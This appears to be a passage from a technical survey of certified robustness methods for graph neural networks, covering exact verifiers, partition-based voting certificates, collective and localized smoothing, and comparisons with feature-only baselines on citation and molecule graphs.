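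An ordinary network can be very fragile. On MUTAG, with one deletion permitted, GNNev decided all 188 molecules and found only six to be robust. Changing a single feature can also alter many predictions. In a fraud-detection task on a graph of Amazon users, changing only the length of the username, to between 1 and 10 characters, altered the prediction for 29.1% of the tested users when the network took the mean over each user's neighbours.

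### Searching without a general solver

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general solver with many quick tests. Their tool, RobLight, starts by treating every link that the attacker could change as undecided. It runs the network on the graph closest to the original to see whether the label changes. It also calculates bounds on the scores. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every rival, no attack can succeed. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

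If neither test is conclusive, RobLight picks an undecided link, preferably near the target, and considers the graphs with and without it separately. Once every link is decided, running the network gives the exact answer, so the search always finishes in principle. In the worst case, the number of graphs doubles with each additional link.

Changing a link affects only nearby nodes, so RobLight saves time by storing and reusing all the other values. It also multiplies each neighbour's values by the network's weights before adding them up, which gives narrower bounds. For networks that add up neighbours' values, RobLight's optimisations cut the average time from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds on Cora tasks that it could also solve without them.

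Lu and colleagues compared the tools on four-layer networks, checking all rival labels. They tested each node in Cora against an attacker who could delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 links, for a total of 10,832 tasks. Each tool had 300 seconds per task, and its average time includes only the tasks it solved.

| How the network combines neighbours | Solved by RobLight | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
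|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.27 s |
| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.64 s |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.00 s |

RobLight can also find the exact certified radius. For the network that uses sums, a single deletion could change the label of 580 of Cora's 2,708 papers. The tool found no successful attack on 1,447 papers and ran out of time on 17. The other 664 had radii between one and seven. The tests treat citations as one-way links, so a paper has only two incoming links on average and the attacker often has little to delete.

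However, GNNev handles changed features, and its type of solver can produce a proof that a separate program can check, which RobLight cannot do.

### What each method assumes

All of these methods cover evasion but not poisoning. Each method in the table can assume a limit on the changes at each node, and all but policy iteration can also assume a limit on the total number of changes.

| Method | Network | Permitted changes | If there is no certificate |
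|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann, 2019 | Graph convolutional network | Words, with fixed links | Attack found or undecided |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann, policy iteration | Linear in PageRank | Added and deleted links, with fixed features | Attack found |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann, linear program | Linear in PageRank | Added and deleted links, with fixed features | Attack found or undecided |
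| Zügner and Günnemann, 2020 | Graph convolutional network | Deletions from the received graph, with fixed features | Undecided |
| GNNev | Sum, maximum or mean | Added and deleted links from a given list, and features within given ranges | Attack found, or out of time |
| RobLight | Sum, maximum or mean | Added and deleted links from a given list, with fixed features | Attack found, or out of time |

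The lists matter most when the attacker can add links. In GNNev's tests on Cora that allowed new links, each paper could receive only one, which the experimenters picked at random from about 2,700 possibilities. GNNev solved all of these tasks, but a real attacker would choose the link. Outside small graphs such as molecules, only Bojchevski and Günnemann let the attacker add links between any two nodes, and their method requires a network that is linear in PageRank.

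## How does splitting a graph into voting parts give a guarantee?

Hammoudeh and Lowd avoided random sampling by giving each voting network its own fixed set of pixels. A defender can similarly divide a graph's edges among T parts, classify each part and return the most common label. A changed edge can then alter only one vote, whatever type of GNN classifies the parts. The difficulty is that each part has very few edges.

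### One edge, one vote

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for graph classification. Every node has a fixed number. To assign an edge to one of T parts, the method joins the numbers of the edge's two nodes into a string and applies a *hash function*, which turns any text into a large whole number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The remainder when this number is divided by T determines the part. Each part keeps all the nodes and their features, but only about 1/T of the edges. A single GNN, trained on similar parts of the training graphs, labels all T parts.

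As with partitioned pixels, the winning label withstands r changed edges if it leads by more than 2r votes, so with T = 30 and a vote of 24 to 6, the certified radius is eight. No radius can exceed T/2. (For some vote counts, the formula in the theorem by Xia and colleagues is one too high, because it allows equality where their own proof requires a strict inequality.)

The part an edge goes to must not depend on the other edges. Suppose a defender lists a graph's edges in order and assigns them to parts A, B and C in turn. The graph has the edges 1–2, 1–4, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, and an attacker adds 1–3, which becomes second in the list. Every later edge moves to another part, and all three votes may change. If the defender instead assigns each edge by the remainder when the sum of its two node numbers is divided by three, the new edge affects only part B.

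| Part | Dealt in order, before | Dealt in order, after | By node numbers, before | By node numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2, 3–4 | 1–2, 2–3, 5–6 | 1–2, 4–5 | 1–2, 4–5 |
| B | 1–4, 4–5 | 1–3, 3–4 | 3–4 | 1–3, 3–4 |
| C | 2–3, 5–6 | 1–4, 4–5 | 1–4, 2–3, 5–6 | 1–4, 2–3, 5–6 |

The hash does not have to be secret, because the bound already assumes that an attacker can aim each change at a different part. The guarantee does require the node numbers to stay the same. An ordinary GNN gives the same answer however the nodes are numbered, but here an attacker who could renumber them would reshuffle the parts without changing any edges. This could happen with graphs made from computer code, for example, if inserting one line renumbers all the lines after it.

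### Results for whole graphs

Xia and colleagues tested eight datasets with T = 30. On six of them, accuracy without an attack was at most 3% lower than for an ordinary GNN, and on the other two it was up to 15% lower. On MUTAG, certified accuracy for one changed edge was 92%.

The atoms alone probably account for much of that figure. A MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, so if a hash spreads them over 30 parts, about half the parts contain no bonds. Those parts are identical, so the GNN must give them all the same label, based only on the atoms.

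The voting method certified more graphs than three smoothing methods in most cases. But the comparison put Bojchevski and colleagues' method at a disadvantage by adding and deleting edges with the same probability, 30%, when that method is designed to use a much lower probability for additions. The voting method's speed advantage is clearer. It classified the MUTAG test set in 8 seconds, compared with 25 to 48 seconds for the smoothing methods, which need 1,000 random copies of each molecule.

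Xia and colleagues also suggest classifying single nodes by treating each node and its surroundings as a small graph. In a test where an attacker could change up to five edges in each small graph, an ordinary GNN's accuracy fell from 76% to 2%, while the voting classifier was still right for 68%. However, a radius for the small graph does not apply to the full graph, because a single new link in the full graph can bring in another node and its links to the existing neighbours, which changes several edges of the small graph at once.

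### Whole nodes and their features

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing the full graph. It also lets the attacker add or delete whole nodes and change node features.

Their *edge-centred* division assigns edges to parts with the same kind of hash as before. A new node with 40 links can affect up to 40 parts. The node is also present in the other parts, but it has no links there, so it cannot send messages to other nodes. The number of parts a changed node can affect therefore depends on how many links it has, which is a weakness against an attacker who creates one fake account and connects it to hundreds of users.

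With the *node-centred* division, the new node can change at most one vote, however many links it has. This division treats every link as two one-way links and assigns each to a part according to the node that sends the message, so all the messages a node sends are in the same part. In the other parts, the node can only receive messages, so it can't affect any other node.

A changed link between nodes u and v now appears in two parts, one for each direction, but it can still change at most one of a target node's votes. If u and v belong to different parts, v receives u's message in u's part but cannot pass it on, so only v's label can change there. In v's part, only u's label can change. No other target node's votes change in this case.

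For node classification, the guarantee holds only if the target node's own features are unchanged, a condition missing from the theorems. Every part contains the target node with all its features, so an attacker who changes those features can alter every vote. The proof covers only how a changed node affects other nodes.

In graph classification, even a node without links can influence the result, because the GNN combines all the nodes into one prediction. The node-centred version therefore removes from each part the nodes that belong to other parts. Li and Wang describe no such step for the edge-centred version, and without one a single added node could change all the votes.

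### Two hundred changes

Splitting the graph reduces accuracy only slightly. With the edge-centred version, a graph convolutional network's accuracy fell from 73% to 70% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 81% on PubMed. The certified figures look much higher than those from smoothing. Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for 200 changes in node classification and about 60% for ten changes in graph classification.

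Certifying 200 changes takes at least 400 parts. In the version of Cora-ML used here, a paper has 5.6 links on average, so a typical paper has no links in at least 394 of 400 parts. In each of those parts, the shared GNN receives only the paper's own words as input, so it must return the same label. These 394 identical votes give the paper a certified radius of at least 193, even if links easily fool the GNN. With this many parts, the method is almost a feature-only classifier, which is why certified accuracy can stay so close to accuracy without an attack.

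Li and Wang also tested two larger applications. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, using 80 parts lowered accuracy from 72% to 68% and raised prediction time from 1.1 to 107 seconds. On Big-Vul, a collection of code graphs labeled as vulnerable or harmless, accuracy was 69% with 30 parts and 70% without the defence. About 60% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would be about 60% accurate.

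### One model for each part

All these votes come from the same trained GNN, so an attacker who adds one edge to the training graph may change the GNN's weights and, in principle, every vote. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore train a separate model for each part in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. Their method, PGNNCert, uses each model to classify only its own part of the test graph.

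If training is deterministic, with the same random seed every time, an attack that does not affect the training data in a part leaves that part's model unchanged. The certificate therefore only requires counting how many models an attack can alter. PGNNCert trains 50 models for node classification and 60 for graph classification, far fewer than smoothing would need.

| Change | AGNNCert or PGNNCert, edge-centred | AGNNCert, node-centred | PGNNCert, node-centred |
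|---|---|---|---|
| One added or deleted edge | 1 vote | 1 vote | 2 votes |
| One added or deleted node with m links | Up to m votes | 1 vote | 1 vote |
| Changed features of one node with m links | Up to m votes | 1 vote | 1 vote |

The table's figures are for node classification, where one changed edge can alter two models' votes in the node-centred version of PGNNCert. This is because each end of the edge may be a labeled training node, and the changed messages to the two ends can alter different models. If 50 models vote 39 to 11, the prediction withstands 13 altered models. That covers 13 changed edges in the edge-centred version but only six in the node-centred one. In graph classification, a changed edge can alter only one vote in either version.

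The last row again has exceptions. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that PGNNCert's guarantee for features applies only to graph classification, because in node classification every part contains every node. Changing the features of a single labeled training node could therefore alter all 50 models. The proof still works for nodes that are neither labeled for training nor the target.

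In Li and colleagues' tests with a graph convolutional network, splitting the graph lowered accuracy without an attack from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 83% or 85% on PubMed, depending on the division, but raised it by one point on Citeseer. With 60 parts and the node-centred division, 58.8% of the Cora-ML test papers were classified correctly and would still be if 25 of the models were altered, which is enough to cover 12 changed edges.

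For graph classification, PGNNCert was compared with bagging on two collections of protein graphs. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the training graphs.

| Certified accuracy | No changes | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PROTEINS, PGNNCert edge-centred | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| PROTEINS, PGNNCert node-centred | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
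| DD, bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DD, PGNNCert edge-centred | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD, PGNNCert node-centred | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

PGNNCert is clearly better than bagging, but its radii are still small. The attacker's budget covers all the training graphs together, and PROTEINS has over a thousand graphs, averaging 73 edges each. Like MUTAG, PROTEINS also has only two labels, so always predicting the more common one would score about 50% or more.

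### Ten labels for seven topics

Gosch and colleagues extend the guarantee to *label flipping*, where the attacker gives some training nodes wrong labels. They also state the general rule that the part for an edge or a label may depend on that item and on anything the attacker cannot change, but not on other items the attacker could change. Their hash uses the features of the nodes involved, so renumbering the nodes has no effect, but the guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot change those features. If an attacker could change one word in a paper with 40 links, all 40 links might move to other parts.

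To certify against flipped labels, they divide the labels among the parts and give every model the full graph, so one wrong label affects only one model. This works well for images because there are so many labeled training images. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* certifies 50% of the test images against 392 flipped labels. Cora-ML has only 843 training labels in this experiment. With 80 parts, each model gets about ten labels for seven topics, and the vote is right for only about 40% of the test papers. A single graph convolutional network trained on all the labels is right for 79%.

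The remedy is to let each model create more labels for itself:

1. Starting from its few true labels, each part spreads scores along the links and adopts the 50 highest-scoring new labels for each topic.
2. It trains a GNN on all these labels and adopts the 50 most confident predictions for each topic.
3. It trains the final GNN on the enlarged set.

The invented labels don't weaken the proof even if they are wrong, because each part creates them without using the labels in any other part. A flipped label can therefore still affect only one vote. The procedure typically restores accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and with 80 parts it can certify up to 40 flipped labels. It also scales to ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers.

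Gosch and colleagues compared their method with LabelCert, a 2025 method that calculates the exact effect of flipped labels, but only for infinitely wide networks and small sets of labels. On a version of Cora-ML with two topics, certified accuracy was 66.5% for their method and 68.7% for LabelCert when the attacker could flip 5% of the labels. At 10%, certified accuracy fell to 36.2% and 32.6%, and always giving the same answer would probably have scored higher than either. Few other poisoning certificates exist for graphs. Gosch and colleagues mention one for changed node features, again limited to infinitely wide networks, and a smoothing method for added nodes.

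All the invented labels rely on *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to have the same label. In tests on artificial graphs, the method began to help when 60% of links joined nodes with the same label, and it worked well once that share passed 70%. In Cora the share is 81%. With less homophily, the certificates would still be valid, but the invented labels would often be wrong and accuracy would fall.

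### Does the vote still use the links?

Dividing the edges has a similar problem. In Cora-ML, hardly any nodes remain connected once there are more than 50 parts. Gosch and colleagues found that, without further help, the vote became less accurate than a feature-only classifier at about 30 parts. A feature-only classifier ignores all edges, so its ordinary accuracy is also its certified accuracy against any number of changed edges. A structural certificate is therefore useful only if it guarantees a higher accuracy than that.

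They then ran PGNNCert's published code on its original data splits, with 60 parts and the node-centred division, and it scored below a feature-only classifier on every dataset in the comparison. The papers' separate results look less one-sided. Li and colleagues report 83% to 85% on PubMed, where the feature-only classifier reached 73% in Gosch and colleagues' main experiments. But those figures come from different splits and training methods, so the direct comparison is better evidence. The PGNNCert paper includes no feature-only baseline.

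The criticism also applies to the attacks on nodes that PGNNCert covers in node classification, because a feature-only classifier is unaffected by new unlabeled nodes or by changed features of nodes that are neither training nodes nor the target. It is unclear whether the criticism applies to graph classification, which Gosch and colleagues did not test.

Their own method adds edges to replace the missing ones. In each part, a GNN trained on the few real edges predicts a label for every node. The method then connects the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently assigns to the same label, usually adding up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph had, and trains a second GNN on the result. Gosch and colleagues call this link prediction, although it aims to join nodes with the same label rather than recover the real edges. With 800 parts, the method can certify predictions against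 up to 400 changed edges, and its certified accuracy starts above that of the feature-only classifier. Finding and using so many extra edges is slow, and the method does not scale to ogbn-arxiv.

Covering both flipped labels and changed edges is even harder, because each part has few labels and few edges. On the small citation graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions withstood even one change. The PubMed graph is large enough to split into 200 parts.

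The paper also tests how much these certificates understate robustness by attacking the 800-part vote with edges chosen to mislead a single graph convolutional network. Accuracy barely changed, but this is weak evidence about the worst case because the attack was not designed for a vote. The paper lists designing attacks against a vote as an open problem.

It is also unclear how much the real edges contribute to the improvement over the feature-only classifier. With 800 parts, each part of Cora-ML has only about ten of the 7,981 real edges, so the first GNN relies almost entirely on node features. Its predictions then determine the artificial edges. A defender could create artificial edges this way without using any real ones, and the resulting classifier would be unaffected by any number of changes to the real edges. Gosch and colleagues compare their method only with a plain feature-only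 classifier, which does not get this extra training step.

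## What is gained from knowing that graph networks are local?

Randomized smoothing ignores how a GNN passes messages, so its certificates also allow for influences that the network cannot transmit. A node's *receptive field* is the part of the graph that can affect its prediction. In a network with L layers it extends L steps from the node, so changing a paper five links away has no effect on a two-layer network's prediction. This limits an attacker, because a few changes cannot damage predictions everywhere in the graph at once, and messages from the attacker's nodes can reach a node only along short paths, which random deletion can cut.

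To use this limit, the defender has to know the network's depth, and the network must not have a step that combines all the nodes. Graph classification ends with such a step, so the limit doesn't help there. The limit is slightly wider for graph convolutional networks. They weight each message by both nodes' numbers of links, so changing a link can matter even if only one of its ends is within L steps. An attacker who can add links can bring any node within reach, so the receptive field has to include the whole graph in that case.

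### One altered graph for all the nodes

A separate certificate for each node covers an attacker who concentrates on that node. Counting the nodes that pass gives a valid guarantee for an attack on all of them, but a pessimistic one, because it lets the attacker use a different altered graph against each node. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, instead calculate how many predictions must survive any single altered graph. (The paper first appeared at a conference in 2021.)

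Their *collective certificate* builds on any method that certifies single nodes, such as sparsity-aware smoothing. For node n, let c_n be the smallest number of changes that its own certificate does not cover, which is its certified radius plus one. Suppose the attacker can change r words in the whole graph, and let b_m be the number of changed words in paper m. Changes outside n's receptive field cannot affect its prediction, so only those inside count towards c_n. The attacker's best result is then no better than the solution of this problem:

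maximise t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N, subject to

c_n t_n ≤ the sum of b_m over all m in n's receptive field, for every node n, and

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N ≤ r.

Each b_m is a whole number and each t_n is 0 or 1. A node can have t_n = 1 only if its receptive field contains enough changes to exceed its own certificate. If the maximum is M, at least N − M predictions stay the same under every attack within the budget. For deleted links, the same problem counts changes to links instead of papers.

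Suppose a citation graph has two groups of five papers, so far apart that no link is in the receptive fields of papers from both groups. Every link within a group is in the receptive fields of all five papers in that group. In group A, three papers have a certified radius of 0 and two have a radius of 1. In group B, two have a radius of 0 and three have a radius of 1.

If the attacker can delete one link, separate certificates cover only the five papers with a radius of 1. But the deleted link can be in only one group. Deleting it could change up to three predictions in A or two in B, so at least seven of the ten stay the same. With two deletions, separate certificates cover no papers, while the collective certificate still guarantees at least five predictions, however the attacker divides the deletions between the groups.

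The collective certificate guarantees how many predictions will stay the same, but not which ones. After one deletion, seven of the ten papers keep their labels, but any of the five with a radius of 0 could be among the other three. The guarantee is useful to someone who wants to know how much damage an attack could do overall, but not to the owner of a particular account. It also holds only if all predictions come from the same graph. If a service classifies users at different times, an attacker could change the graph in between and attack each user with the full budget.

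### The relaxed problem and its results

Solving the problem exactly can take days, so Schuchardt and colleagues let all the variables take fractional values, which turns it into a linear program. This can only help the attacker, so the guarantee remains valid. In the example with two deletions, the worst fractional attack deletes one link in each group. It changes the predictions for the five papers with a radius of 0 and counts as half a lost prediction for each of the five with a radius of 1. The total is 7.5 lost predictions, leaving 2.5. Since the true number is whole, at least three predictions are guaranteed to survive, compared with five in the exact solution.

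On Cora, the exact version took up to 94 hours for a single certificate. At the small budgets where the two versions could be compared, the relaxed version certified at most 4.3 percentage points fewer predictions. The relaxed version took an average of 0.29 seconds on Citeseer and 336 seconds on PubMed.

In the best-known result, the average certified radius of a smoothed graph convolutional network on Citeseer rose from 7 to 351 deleted words. For added words, with Zügner and Günnemann's analytical certificate as the starting point, it rose from 17 to 971. These averages do not describe a typical paper in the graph, because Schuchardt and colleagues average over all budgets, weighting each by the share of predictions certified at that budget. Certifying 1% of predictions for every budget up to 1,000 changes gives an average of 500, while certifying all of them up to ten changes gives an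 average of 5. A budget of 351 words is also small for a graph with 2,110 papers, at about one word for every six papers.

A comparison at a fixed share of predictions is easier to interpret. When the attacker could delete both words and links on Cora-ML, separate certificates guaranteed half the predictions against at most six deleted words, while the collective certificate guaranteed half against up to 39. The improvement is still large and requires no new votes.

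The program can also include limits on the attacker that the separate certificates ignore. With 1,000 deleted links on Cora-ML, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified predictions. If the attacker controls a fixed number of nodes and can delete a limited number of links at each, the certified share eventually stops falling as the total budget grows, because the attacker can't use the extra deletions.

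### Different noise for different predictions

Receptive fields are little help when a network uses the whole graph, as APPNP does by spreading each node's prediction along the links. Even then, nearby nodes usually matter most. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses different noise for different predictions. To classify a paper in a citation graph, it adds little noise to the papers most closely connected to that paper and more noise to the rest. The network can still use the relevant words, while the strong noise elsewhere protects against distant changes.

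Each change then has a weight that depends on where it is, and the weight is lower where the noise is stronger. A prediction is safe as long as the total weight of the changes stays below a threshold. Suppose papers A and B both have a threshold of 5. A change near A adds 1 to A's total and 0.1 to B's, and a change near B adds 0.1 to A's total and 1 to B's. Five changes near A are enough to reach A's threshold. Reaching both thresholds takes ten changes, because each change adds 1.1 to the combined total and the two thresholds add up to 10. With nine changes, at least one prediction is therefore safe. A strict receptive field is the special case in which all changes outside it have a weight of zero.

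The existing certificates for discrete data become very slow when the noise has many levels. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore derive a faster certificate from the mean and variance of the network's scores. With APPNP on Citeseer, the best localized model was about seven percentage points more accurate than any model with uniform noise, and average radii for deleted words were up to three times as large. Some of the gain in radius comes from the new certificate, which outperformed the older one for deletions even with uniform noise.

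The other results are mixed. On Cora-ML, raising the average radius for deleted words by at least 50% lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. For added words, the new certificate is weak when the noise rarely adds words, and with a six-layer graph convolutional network some models with uniform noise did better. The graph experiments changed only words, so they do not show how well the method would work for links.

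Localized smoothing also needs separate random copies for each kind of noise. On Citeseer, it divided 500,000 copies among five groups of papers, so each prediction had only 100,000. For image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, localized smoothing used 15 kinds of noise. It did better than uniform noise for the more accurate models when both methods had the same number of copies per pixel, but lost most of this advantage when both had the same total number.

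### Intercepting messages from controlled nodes

An attacker who controls an account or a web page can rewrite all of it. A certificate that counts changed words would need a radius of 2,879, the size of the vocabulary, to cover one rewritten paper in Cora-ML, but the average radii for word smoothing were below 20. Node-centred voting can cover such attackers. Scholten and colleagues instead delete links and hide nodes at random, so that in most copies of the graph no message from a controlled node reaches the target.

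Their method deletes each link with probability p₋ and masks each node with probability p_n, replacing all its features with a fixed placeholder. The attacker can rewrite any r nodes but can't change the links. A controlled node w can influence the target only if w is unmasked and every link survives on at least one route between them. The probability of this is at most

Δ_w = (1 − p_n) × [1 − the product of (1 − (1 − p₋)^s) over all routes],

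where s is the number of links on a route, and only routes with at most L links count. The formula treats the routes as independent. If some of them share a link, they tend to fail together, so the true probability is lower and the bound still holds.

The defender does not know which nodes the attacker controls and has to assume the worst ones. With Δ_1 to Δ_r as the r largest values in the receptive field, the probability that any controlled node gets a message through is at most

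Δ = 1 − (1 − Δ_1)(1 − Δ_2) … (1 − Δ_r).

The rest of the proof, including the two-label condition, is the same as for randomized ablation.

The table gives the formula's results for p₋ = 0.31 and p_n = 0.794, the values Scholten and colleagues use in one experiment. It assumes that each controlled node has a single route and that no two routes share a link.

| Controlled nodes | Probability that a node's message arrives | Certified nodes if the vote is unanimous | Certified nodes if the top two shares are 0.90 and 0.05 |
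|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only, at any distance | 0.206 | 3 | 2 |
| One link from the target | 0.142 | 4 | 3 |
| Two links from the target | 0.098 | 6 | 5 |

Deleting links therefore helps most against distant attackers. As with ablation, the noise alone sets an upper limit on the radius, so drawing more copies soon stops helping. Certifying Cora-ML took 17 seconds with 2,000 copies, compared with up to 25 minutes for sparsity-aware smoothing.

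Masking 79% of the nodes usually hides the target's own words too. Scholten and colleagues address this with a *skip connection*, which also gives the network the target's unmasked features. The guarantee then holds only if the attacker does not control the target. With these probabilities and a skip connection, a graph attention network was 79% accurate on Cora-ML. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph convolutional network with similar noise and a skip connection was only 53% accurate.

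Sparser graphs have fewer routes to intercept. A preprocessing step that reduced Cora-ML from 15,962 one-way links to 14,606 clearly improved the certificates against nodes two links away, while accuracy stayed at 80%. This assumes that the attacker acts after the preprocessing and cannot influence which links are removed.

### Nodes that the attacker adds

Message interception requires the defender to know the routes messages can take, but new nodes bring new links. If the attacker has already added the nodes, their links are visible in the received graph, and Scholten and colleagues note that deleting links then gives a guarantee against the added nodes as well. Certifying a clean graph in advance is harder because the new links could be anywhere.

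*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) certifies against r new nodes with any features and at most m links each. Its noise deletes whole nodes as well as links, since deleting a new node removes all its links at once. Suppose the attacker adds ten nodes with five links each. If the noise deletes only links, each with probability 0.9, it removes all 50 new links in only 0.5% of the copies (0.9⁵⁰). If it also deletes each node with probability 0.9, each new node loses its influence with probability at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.959, and all ten do so in 66% of the copies. A label with a vote share of 0.80 on the clean graph would then keep a share of at least 0.53.

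For an attack of this size, the reported certified accuracy is 35%, or 55% for a variant designed for poisoning. Two methods adapted from earlier work certified nothing. The limit on links is essential, because a new node with hundreds of links would be much harder to cut off. Many published attacks observe such a limit to avoid detection, but a real attacker does not have to.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines this noise with a collective certificate, so the attacker has to divide the new nodes' links among all the targets. For a two-layer network, the optimisation problem contains products of unknown links, because a message can pass from one new node through another. A standard relaxation needs a variable for each pair of new nodes and each target, or about two million for 140 new nodes and 100 targets. The paper's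 version records only how many other new nodes each one links to. This reduces the number to about 14,000, and the problem takes about a minute to solve.

The table shows results for 100 Citeseer papers that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly. Each new node has at most four links, and the noise deletes links with probability 0.9 and nodes with probability 0.8.

| New nodes | Separate certificates | Collective, standard relaxation | Collective, improved relaxation |
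|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

A rough calculation explains most of these figures. A message from a new node survives a direct link with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so 35 direct links are enough to break a target's certificate, even with a unanimous vote. Fifty new nodes can supply that many to any one target, so separate certificates cover no targets. But 140 new nodes have only 560 links in total, enough for 16 targets, which would leave 84% certified. The linear program certifies slightly fewer because it also counts indirect routes and partial attacks. Partial attacks also explain why the linear program does worse than separate certificates at 20 nodes, where no target can receive 35 links. Lai and colleagues suggest using both certificates, since they can use the same votes.

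The proof appears to have a gap for graph convolutional networks, one of the two types of GNN tested. It assumes that a prediction stays the same if no message from a new node arrives within two steps. But a new node three steps away can link to a paper two steps away, which changes the weight of that paper's message. Graph attention networks do not use these weights, so they avoid the problem.

With this much noise, genuine links rarely survive either. A paper with four links has none of them in at least 92% of the copies, so the GNN has to rely almost entirely on the paper's own words. A classifier that used only those words would keep 100% of its correct predictions, compared with 81.2% here. Lai and colleagues excluded settings in which the smoothed GNN was less accurate than such a classifier, so the method's benefit depends on how much more accurate the GNN is in the remaining settings.

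## When is a certified figure worth having?

A classifier that ignores whatever the attacker can change can have an arbitrarily large certified radius. Under randomized ablation, a classifier that keeps no pixels has an unlimited radius, but it gives every image the same label, so the problem is obvious. The problem is harder to notice on a graph, because a GNN with all the links removed still has the node features and may classify most nodes correctly.

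### The erased graph

Smoothing removes all information about a graph's links when its two noise probabilities, p₋ for deleting a link and p₊ for adding one, sum to 1. A linked pair of papers stays linked in a noisy copy with probability 1 − p₋, and an unlinked pair becomes linked with probability p₊. If these are equal, the noisy copies don't depend on the original links, so changing the links cannot change a vote share. The likelihood ratio in the proof by Bojchevski and colleagues is then 1 for every copy.

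The simplest way to erase a graph is to flip every pair with probability one half, which produced the flat accuracy curves that Wang and colleagues observed. But an erased graph can also have about as many links as the real one. With p₋ = 0.998 and p₊ = 0.002, a noisy copy of Cora-ML has about 7,900 links, compared with 7,981 in the real graph, but the positions of those links are entirely random.

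Weaker noise preserves some information, though perhaps too little to matter. In the Cora experiment with a flip rate of 0.3, the noise gave a paper about 810 random neighbours, compared with about four real ones. You can't tell from the radius alone whether the real links contributed anything.

### What the features achieve alone

As with the voting methods, a structural certificate is worth having only if it guarantees a higher accuracy than a feature-only classifier achieves. The table compares feature-only networks with graph convolutional networks. The first four rows come from the 2026 poisoning paper by Gosch and colleagues, and the others come from *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (Katsman, Lou and Gilbert, 2024).

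| Graph | Source | Feature-only | Graph convolutional network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Gosch and colleagues | 74.0% | 78.8% | +4.8 |
| CiteSeer | Gosch and colleagues | 70.4% | 67.5% | −2.9 |
| Cora | Gosch and colleagues | 67.8% | 76.2% | +8.4 |
| PubMed | Gosch and colleagues | 73.1% | 83.7% | +10.6 |
| Cora | Katsman and colleagues | 69.4% | 81.3% | +11.9 |
| PubMed | Katsman and colleagues | 86.8% | 78.8% | −8.0 |
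| Amazon Computers | Katsman and colleagues | 82.6% | 82.6% | 0.0 |
| Amazon Photo | Katsman and colleagues | 88.0% | 91.2% | +3.2 |
| Coauthor CS | Katsman and colleagues | 92.8% | 91.1% | −1.7 |
| Coauthor Physics | Katsman and colleagues | 94.8% | 92.8% | −2.0 |

Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so the last column is the most that a structural certificate for that network could add. On CiteSeer and the two Coauthor graphs, it could add nothing. The possible gain is larger for more accurate GNNs. In tests by Gosch and colleagues, APPNP reached 85.1% on Cora-ML and 83.4% on Cora, 11 and 16 points above the feature-only network. Their own structural certificate starts from an accuracy of about 76%, which on Cora-ML would be only two points above the feature-only network.

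The two PubMed rows differ because the baseline's accuracy depends on how carefully it is trained. Gosch and colleagues used a feature-only network with eight hidden units and fixed settings, while Katsman and colleagues tuned theirs thoroughly. On Amazon Computers, tuning raised accuracy from a previously published 44.9% to 82.6%. Katsman and colleagues took their GNN figures from earlier papers, so different training data may explain part of the gaps. But if a feature-only classifier can reach 86.8% on PubMed, the voting methods described earlier offer no useful structural guarantee there, since they were only 81% to 85% accurate even without an attack.

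On Cora, the smoothed network's certified accuracy for five changed edges is 55%, below the 61.6% accuracy of an older, untuned network that uses only the papers' features. However, the 55% comes from a sample of 100 test papers, so its margin of error is about ten points.

Attacks can also show that a structural certificate would be useless, because certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) attacked several defended GNNs on Cora-ML and Citeseer, adapting the attacks to the defences. Once enough edges were changed, the defended networks were less accurate than a feature-only network, so no certificate could make them worth using against attacks of that size.

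Feature-only networks can also learn from the links indirectly through *distillation*, in which a GNN learns from the graph and a feature-only network then learns to imitate the GNN's outputs. *Distilling Graph Geometry* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) refines this by also matching how the GNN represents each node's neighbourhood. The finished network doesn't take the graph as input, so links changed after training can't affect it, but an attacker who changed them before training could still influence it through the GNN. A distilled network is therefore the fairest baseline against evasion, and it may be more accurate than the baselines in the table.

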